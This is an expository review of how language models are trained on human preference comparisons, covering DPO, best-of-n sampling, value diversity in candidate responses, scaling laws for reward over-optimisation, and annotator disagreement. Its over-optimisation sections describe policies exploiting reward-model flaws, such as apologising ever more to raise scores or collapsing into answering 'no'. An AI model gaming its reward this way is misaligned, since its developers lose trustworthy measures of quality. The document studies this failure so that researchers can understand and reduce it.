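1. Taking the logarithm of the solution and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
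2. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. The quantity that nobody could compute is gone.
3. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the predicted probability of the recorded choice: σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]).
4. As with the reward model, the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset:

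L(π) = −average of log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

The term with y⁺ measures how much more probable the chosen response is under the policy than under the reference model, and the term with y⁻ does the same for the rejected response. Each term is an implicit score, and the loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Dividing by π₀ makes the score depend on how much the probability has changed, so a phrase doesn't raise the score just because it was already common.

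At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose a few updates double the probability of the chosen response and halve that of the rejected one. With β = 0.5, the predicted probability rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. With β = 0.1, the same change raises the predicted probability only to 0.53, so training pushes the two responses' probabilities further apart. β therefore controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, although the formula contains no separate penalty for that distance.

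Each update pushes up the probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability the policy currently gives to the wrong choice. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. Even with it, the chosen response can become less probable, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, which also grows if both become less probable and the rejected one falls faster.

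In theory, DPO and RLHF should lead to the same policy if the Bradley-Terry model is right, there is enough data, and training finds the optimum. In practice, DPO learns from the stored responses, whereas in RLHF the policy keeps generating new ones and the reward model scores them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, uses reinforcement learning for this reason. It takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF, not the stored responses or the annotators' choices, and gets all its scores from an existing open reward model.

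Experiments comparing the methods disagree. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion weights on OpenAI's summarisation comparisons. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges comparing the two directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarise, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO.

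A more controlled test suggests that the problem was PPO's search, not the objective. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and an automatic classifier supplied the true reward. DPO got more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier. But Wang and colleagues cite earlier NVIDIA work in which REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, another reinforcement learning algorithm, did substantially better than both PPO and DPO on similar data. The choice of algorithm and how carefully it is tuned probably matter more than whether there is a separate reward model.

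### Using the scores without training the policy

A reward model can also influence responses without changing the language model's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

How much this helps depends on n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures success by win rate, roughly the chance that a method's response scores higher than a single response from the unmodified model. Win rate doesn't depend on the size of the scores, which has no fixed meaning. If the same reward model does the choosing and the judging, the win rate is n/(n + 1), ignoring ties, because the n candidates and the one opposing response all come from the same model and are equally likely to score highest. That is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99%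 for n = 128. Going from 16 to 128 responses takes eight times as much computation for five more percentage points, and human judges may see a smaller gain because the reward model makes mistakes.

When Rafailov and colleagues tested best-of-n on HH-RLHF conversations, the gains levelled off by 128 responses. DPO did about as well or better with only one response. They considered best-of-n impractical for everyday use because the model must generate n responses to every user's question. It remains useful in research for measuring how good a reward model is without the complications of reinforcement learning.

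Reward-guided decoding intervenes earlier, while the response is still being written. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule. At each step the probability of a possible next piece of text is proportional to

π₀(next piece | prompt and text so far) · exp(w · r(prompt, text including that piece))

Suppose the response about the sister so far reads "I'm so", and the language model gives "surprised" a probability of 0.6 and "sorry" 0.3. If the reward model scores the text 0 with "surprised" and 1 with "sorry", a weight of w = 2 multiplies the odds of "sorry" against "surprised" by 7.4. This raises the share of "sorry" in the two words' combined probability from 33% to 79%.

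The rule looks like the solution to the RLHF objective, with w in place of 1/β, but it applies to one piece at a time. The two agree only if the score of an unfinished text correctly reflects all the ways it might continue. Ordinary reward models learn from complete responses, so they may misjudge an opening like "I'm so sorry", which could begin a kind message or a sarcastic one. *GenARM* (2024) addresses this problem by training a reward model to score each next piece directly. It includes a proof that this kind of reward model can still steer a frozen language model to the distributions that the RLHF objective allows.

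The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, notes that many of these methods query the reward model for every candidate piece at every step. Some methods score larger steps, such as one stage of a mathematical argument. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) compares selecting among whole texts with selecting piece by piece, in a simplified setting where the pieces of a text are independent. Selecting among whole texts needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with their length, while selecting piece by piece needs far fewer samples but a reward score at every step.

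These methods let a developer replace the reward model without retraining the language model. But they still depend on the same recorded choices, and any flaw in the reward model, such as a bias toward long answers, will carry over to the output.

### How well it has worked

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project gave the first strong evidence at scale that training on comparisons works. Stiennon and colleagues compared the models' summaries with ones that Reddit users had written. Annotators preferred the summaries from a small policy trained on comparisons 61% of the time, and those from a much larger model trained only on written examples 43% of the time. The project also tested its trained policies on news articles without any further training. After a correction for length, annotators rated the 6.7-billion-weight policy's summaries above the human-written ones in that dataset, so the policy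 had evidently learned something about summaries in general. Still, annotators gave its Reddit summaries the top overall mark only 45% of the time.

In 2022, InstructGPT extended the result from one task to whatever customers asked for. OpenAI tested it on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3.

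Those results overstate what the preference data contributed, because InstructGPT had also learned from responses that annotators wrote. A fairer baseline is the 175-billion-weight model fine-tuned only on those responses. InstructGPT won against that model about 73% of the time, so the preference data still made a substantial difference.

The judges were mostly the people whose choices had trained the model, so OpenAI also hired a separate group who had contributed no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. OpenAI also split its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72% of choices by annotators they had learned from and 70% of choices by the remaining group. These results are good evidence that the model had learned more than individual quirks, but weaker evidence about the wider public, since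 the new judges came from the same suppliers.

Some of the improvements were more than a matter of taste. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it did no better on two tests of social bias.

In the 2025 paper HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues further trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, already a finished assistant, against a reward model built from the general, scientific and programming comparisons. Its score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, and from 8.29 to 9.24 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations marked out of 10. A reward model from NVIDIA's earlier work, used in the same way, raised the Arena Hard score to 80.7. New human comparisons could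 therefore still improve a capable model, and by more than the older data did.

Language models judged these benchmarks, however, and style may account for part of the gain. Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model on the multilingual comparisons. It was better than the English one at picking the correct response on RM-Bench, a test of reward models (82.4% against 79.9%), yet the policy trained with it reached only 69.8 on Arena Hard. When the wrong response was long and the right one short, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Rafailov and colleagues had already found that GPT-4, when simply asked which summary was better, favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. If the benchmark judges had the same bias, the English reward model's stronger bias toward length would have given it an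 advantage. The different languages and subjects in the training data could also explain the gap.

### What the formulas assume

In every formula above, the score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the response. This makes the mathematics work, but it commits the developer to four assumptions about the people who chose between responses.

Training fits one scoring function to everyone's comparisons. The formula has no term for the annotator, so if some people want sympathy first and others want advice, the result is a single compromise between them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the procedure aligned InstructGPT with a specific group, mainly its annotators and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

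The loss averages over the pairs as if each choice were independent of the others. InstructGPT's rankings violated this assumption badly, because a single ranking by one person produced up to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled those pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fit the training examples too closely and predicted new choices less well. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking together and averaging their losses solved this problem. It does not account for the dependence between one annotator's choices on different prompts, and some of Anthropic's annotators judged thousands of prompts.

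The formula does not include time, so a choice from the first week of collection counts exactly as much as one from the last. The resulting score also applies unchanged to whoever uses the model years later. Companies do update their data and reward models, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but the updated scores still don't account for time.

Finally, training assumes that the language model doesn't influence the people who choose. The Bradley-Terry model treats each choice as a noisy measurement of an existing score, which doesn't depend on what the policy later writes. The assumption may fail even during collection, since the annotators for HH-RLHF talked with a model before judging its responses. It is a stronger assumption after release, when people may use the same assistant every day. If months of sympathetic replies led someone to want sympathy before advice,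 or to grow tired of it, the scores of the two responses about the sister would still be 1.2 and 0.2.

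## What do the compared responses leave out?

A reward model learns what annotators prefer from their choices between the responses they saw. If the candidate responses collected are too alike, those choices reveal little. The model can generalize to similar responses, but there is less reason to trust its score for a response the less it resembles those in the dataset. This becomes a problem during training, when the policy begins to write responses unlike any that annotators compared.

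### Choosing between similar responses

Suppose the person whose sister lost her job is religious and wants to text her sister that she is praying for her. Neither response in the earlier example mentions prayer. She picks one, and the stored pair doesn't show that she wanted to mention prayer.

The Bradley-Terry model shows why more data of the same kind would not help. Imagine that a response's score depends on only two qualities, its religious content F and its clarity C:

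r(x, y) = g · F(y) + h · C(y)

Training has to find the weights g and h from differences between scores:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = g · [F(y₁) − F(y₂)] + h · [C(y₁) − C(y₂)]

If neither response has any religious content, the first bracket is zero and g drops out of the loss. The model then fits the recorded choices equally well whether annotators love religious content (g = 5) or hate it (g = −5). A million more such pairs would not reduce the uncertainty about g, but a few pairs that differ in religious content would begin to reduce it.

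### What 15,000 people chose

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' ordinary responses vary enough to reveal what people value. YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the national population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four responses. One was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's ordinary response. The same model wrote the other three when instructed to vary their values, and the researchers selected them by hand so that two came from opposite ends of a value dimension and the third was balanced between them.

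Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which prioritize autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. A choice scored 0 at the traditional or survival end, 0.5 in the middle and 1 at the opposite end. Each person's score on a dimension was the average across their choices.

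People's scores varied widely within each of the five countries, with a similar spread in all of them. The researchers gave the prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o judge which way each response leaned compared with the balanced one. In English, almost every model's average fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range, meaning at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values.

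The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis leaves out the times people picked Llama's ordinary response. They did so 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers excluded these choices because the ordinary response usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values, so people often had two options at that end and only one at the other. But excluding them makes people look less content with ordinary responses than they were. With those choices included, people's scores moved towards self-expression, although many people in every country still favoured survival values and the traditional dimension stayed balanced.

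The judge, GPT-4o, is a smaller worry. On the hand-selected responses, it was right about survival and self-expression values 88 to 91% of the time, and about traditional and secular-rational values 80 to 84%. It may do worse on ordinary responses, because the researchers chose these to be clearly distinct. But random mistakes would pull the models' averages towards the middle, so judging errors could make 21 models lean the same way only if GPT-4o were consistently biased.

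Two dimensions do not cover everything people value. Zhang and colleagues treat them as a minimum, because candidate responses that seldom differ even on these two are unlikely to capture finer differences. The survey is good evidence for that narrower claim, even if the exact percentage is unreliable.

### How similar are the models?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured the similarity of responses directly, without sorting them by values. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then scored each pair of responses on a scale where 1 means identical, using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.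 Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same prompt normally are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, grouped responses by the idea they expressed and compared pairs with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, so much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. Answering the same question doesn't explain all of the similarity, since the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

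Schaeffer and colleagues also reran the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, on 15 newer models. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river, while others compared it to sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. An annotator shown two of these responses at random would see two river metaphors about 65% of the time. The example is unusually favourable to the original claim, since responses about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried. They concluded that the published evidence had not established a hivemind, partly because nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

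*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) partly fills that gap. It compares responses from 23 models in 13 languages with human answers to the same prompts, and finds that the effect generally holds across languages. Its size depended far more on how well a model handled a language than on features of the language, such as grammar.

### Asking for different responses

Developers usually draw candidate responses independently and rely on temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is, to vary them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a set of four such responses included one expressing traditional values 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time, averaged over the models. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because a model can express the same values in many different words.

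Drawing more responses would help only slowly. If four independent responses have a 15% chance of including a traditional one, each has about a 4% chance of being traditional. Raising the chance of including one to 60% would take at least 23 responses, more than annotators would want to read for a question about productivity.

The researchers instead asked one model to write all four responses together and told it to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither. For example, when GPT-4o responded four times independently to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", every response began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.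 When asked for four different responses, it offered a chat, help in planning the task, a suggestion to try just five minutes of work, and a reminder that life isn't all about productivity.

To test whether training could use this variety, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM, whose participants had discussed their values and divisive subjects. They prepared three sets of candidate responses for these prompts: independent responses from one Llama model, deliberately different responses from the same model, and PRISM's original responses from 21 models. GPT-4o then simulated an annotator by always choosing the response closest to one particular value.

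They tried four ways of teaching a model that preference. The simplest put ten prompts with their chosen responses into the model's instructions. The others were supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, DPO, and a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge then compared each trained model's responses with those of the original model, so 50% means that training had no effect. These are the results for DPO with the larger of two Llama models:

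| Value to be learned | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Deliberately different, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Adding 20 more models barely helped because they had the same bias as the first, but using one model with a better instruction helped a great deal.

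The experiment isolates the effect of the candidate responses, but it does not show that people would prefer the trained models, because the same judge made the choices and graded the results. The task was easy, since that one judge chose by a single criterion, yet training still mostly failed when the responses were too similar.

The full results are a little more mixed than the researchers' summary, in which the new method improves everything. DPO taught the smaller model some self-expression even with ordinary candidates (68%). With deliberately different candidates, ten examples in the instructions still failed to steer the smaller model towards survival values (43%). The evidence also covers only the two value dimensions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their case for the remedy is weaker than their case that the problem exists.

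They then used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among three deliberately different responses and an ordinary one in the first turn of each conversation, and among four deliberately different responses in later turns. The researchers told annotators to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want, which many earlier projects did not do.

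Llama generated all of Community Alignment's candidate responses, so any value that Llama leaves out when prompted for "diverse values" is still missing from them. The researchers also excluded health, politics and human rights from the prompts they prepared, though annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts.

### When the policy leaves the data behind

Even a varied set of candidate responses covers a tiny fraction of what a language model could write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the compared responses while the policy concentrates on responses that the reward model scores far too high. Those responses may be rare in the dataset or absent from it.

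*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more, its scores rose, and training collapsed. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in their GRPO experiments, where some models trained with PRISM's original candidates and too small a KL penalty ended up answering "no" to almost every statement.

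Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of it. Asking people to judge responses at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers, at OpenAI, used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

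They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d · (a − b · d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. In both, a gives the early gain and b the growing damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. For best-of-n, d² equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve can be worked out for any number of responses. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, values picked here only for illustration, it gives:

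| Responses to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's own score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who watched only that score would notice nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

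They attribute the damage in b mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose that longer answers are always better in the dataset. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the dataset, where extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

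A stronger KL penalty did not improve the best gold score achievable at a given distance from the initial model. It acted like stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. The penalty adds no information about responses further from the initial model.

The gold model stood in for human judges, and its preferences may have been unusually easy for a similar model to learn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a related test that Anthropic ran with human choices. Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. This test probably misses some errors,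 because both halves compared the same kinds of responses and the two reward models could share a mistake.

DPO also over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

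### How much more data helps

The 2022 work left open how the size of the dataset enters the formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a simple mathematical model. Every possible response has a true score drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. There are M comparisons, the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K, and a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

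σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate limits.

1. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective. Moving by a divergence of K can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K), however good the data.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. A response that nobody compared could be good or bad, so in this model choosing it adds nothing on average. The best a policy can do is to pick the best of the compared responses, and the expected best of N draws from a bell curve grows only as fast as σ√(2 log N).

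The second limit means that adding comparisons brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. The limit also implies that the divergence permitted in training should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Training that stops before the policy has diverged that far wastes information, and training beyond that point risks over-optimisation.

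Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over the same range, with a 70-billion-weight gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion weights. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and it sometimes fitted slightly better than the square root when labels were noisy. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

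The theory treats the scores of different responses as unrelated, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. This assumption is too pessimistic, because real reward models generalise. A model trained to prefer a kind text to a cold one will probably also give a high score to a new text that is kind. The over-optimisation curves measure how far this generalisation extends.

A developer can also make old comparisons more useful. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old responses that the current policy is likely to write. This raised the final reward without new labels, where ordinary training had stalled. But reweighting can't add kinds of responses that the dataset doesn't contain.

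### Collecting in rounds

The obvious way to find out what people think of the policy's new responses is to ask them, as Anthropic did in the weekly rounds at the end of the HH-RLHF collection. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained only on the earlier data. The new comparisons also included more high-quality responses, which had been scarce before. Because the improvement might have come from having more data, Anthropic also compared models trained on equal amounts of data, and the results supported the same conclusion.

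Meta worked on a larger scale, collecting more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Meta started with 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets and kept using them throughout. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta then trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense for DPO, since the current policy might rarely write the older responses.

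The formula of Gao and colleagues suggests why rounds should help. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each begins with a new reward model, the gold score becomes

k · (d/k) · [a − b · log(d/k)] = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The rounds therefore add b · d · log k to the score. This offsets some of the damage from moving away from the data, but not errors that enter through a, such as random noise in the reward model. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which the researchers had not tested, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

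### Fixed against fresh comparisons

The companies' use of fresh responses coincided with better models, new annotators and larger budgets, so the effect of the fresh responses is hard to isolate. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes a more controlled comparison. Some policies were trained on a fixed set of pairs, while others generated new responses during training and a preference model chose between them. A separate gold model judged the results. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the policies trained on fresh responses won more often, and that neither larger models nor a different loss function removed the gap.

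In the experiments, policies trained on fixed data were better at identifying the preferred response in a stored pair, but they wrote worse responses. Training on fixed data had taught them to rank other models' writing, which is a different skill from writing well. A developer who checks models only on stored pairs could therefore choose one that writes worse responses.

A model supplied the fresh choices in these experiments, so the advantage came from judging new responses, not from new information about people. That is encouraging for developers who can't afford to collect human choices every week, but it exposes the policy to the preference model's mistakes, and the policies trained on fresh responses did over-optimise. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several other studies in which fresh responses often gave better results, but argues that methods for fixed data are still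 worth improving. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives an open recipe for repeated collection, in which developers train on all the data so far, collect comparisons between new responses, add them to the dataset and start again.

Fresh comparisons help fairly well when a policy drifts away from its data. They help much less when the candidate responses are too alike, because the policy itself writes the new candidates. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that fresh comparisons can expose mistakes in how a model ranks its own responses, but that a good response the model rarely writes will rarely come up for comparison.

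Repeated rounds can make the candidates more alike. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy's probability on fewer responses, and Anthropic noted that this limits the variety of the data it can collect. During the collection for *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that annotators called only negligibly different, or were unsure about, rose sharply over the batches. Meta attributes this to both responses having become equally good. That may be right, but the ratings don't distinguish different responses of equal quality from responses that are nearly the same. For Llama 3, Meta discarded such pairs before training, which removed uninformative comparisons but didn't add more varied ones.

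The two remedies could be combined by having each new policy generate deliberately different responses for each round. Zhang and colleagues leave the best way to collect such data from users over time for future work. Annotators can also add what the models leave out. Llama 3's annotators could edit the response they had chosen, much as Anthropic's contractors could, so a religious annotator could have added the prayer to the text about the lost job. But writing is slow, skilled work, and developers had turned to comparisons to avoid it.

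## How often do annotators disagree, and is it error?

Two annotators who judge the same pair separately agree about three times in four. Most projects could measure agreement only on a sample, because they collected one judgement for most pairs. OpenAI, for instance, drew 10 to 20% of each summarisation annotator's questions from a shared pool and compared the answers.

The table also includes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), and *TaP* (2025), which presents a way of generating preference data automatically. The HH-RLHF figure, from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measures how often annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers, not with one another.

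| Data | Whose judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Annotators | 72% |
| OpenAI summaries | OpenAI's researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Annotators who supplied the training data | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Annotators who only evaluated | 77% |
| HH-RLHF | Annotators compared with Anthropic's researchers | About 63% |
| Sparrow | Raters picking the best of three responses | 67% |
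| *TaP* | Annotators, on 300 pairs | Nearly 80% |

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that annotators in the second InstructGPT group agreed with one another more often than those in the first, although only the first group had passed OpenAI's screening test.

Annotators also agree less when the responses they compare are too alike. Stiennon and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time when a person had written one summary and a weaker model the other. Comparing responses that are too alike also makes it harder to see what people value.

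### Allowing for chance

Two people who flip coins to choose between two responses will agree half the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If annotators pick each of two responses equally often, 73% agreement gives a κ of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46. Sparrow's raters chose among three responses, so chance agreement would be only 33% if all three were equally popular, and their 67% agreement gives a κ of about 0.5. They therefore did slightly better against chance than OpenAI's annotators in the table, although their raw agreement was lower.

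The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people label the same 100 responses as safe or harmful, and each calls 90 of them safe. If their labels were unrelated, they would both say "safe" about 81 times and both say "harmful" about once, so they would agree about 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 85% would therefore give a κ of only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

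For scales with several steps, researchers often use a weighted κ, which penalises opposite verdicts much more than neighbouring ones. Krippendorff's α (alpha) works similarly for any number of annotators.

### What splits annotators

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated why annotators disagree. (This is not the Zhang of the five-country survey.) They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined results.

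In MultiPref, four annotators from a pool of 189 compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. They could call one response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators, from a pool of about 1,000 in the United States, scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers worked out preferences from the differences between scores. NVIDIA's original release left out the samples with the most disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues put them back.

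A pair counts as split here if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were split, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted κ, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

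In each dataset, the researchers read 100 pairs that annotators disagreed on and drew up a list of causes. Three of them then tested the list on 50 more such pairs from each dataset. A disagreement could have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
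| Underspecified request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, the model describes itself or shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
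| Refusing or complying | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two objections to a question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A false statement that some annotators may have missed | 14% | 24% |

Refusals are common only in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Length is the largest cause of disagreement in both datasets. OpenAI's summarisation annotators favoured longer texts on average, but some of them may have preferred shorter ones.

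Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Their method doesn't quite establish this, because the causes are the researchers' diagnoses, not the annotators' own explanations. If two annotators disagree about whether a long answer is better than a short one, they may have different preferences, or one of them may have skimmed. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with κ just under 0.6 on both datasets.

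### How models score the split pairs

If people are split over two responses, a reward model should give them similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One was trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores from the annotators' combined verdicts. It scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.86 points apart when most annotators called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on split pairs and 1.34 on the pairs where annotators disagreed most strongly.

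The researchers also tested whether a small gap could identify the strongly split pairs. On their measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Bradley-Terry reward models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, including those trained on every annotator's choice separately.

Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response did better. One version predicts an average and a variance, and is trained to match its predicted mix of verdicts to the annotators' choices. The best models of this kind reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with little or no loss of accuracy in picking the preferred response. They would still miss many of the split pairs.

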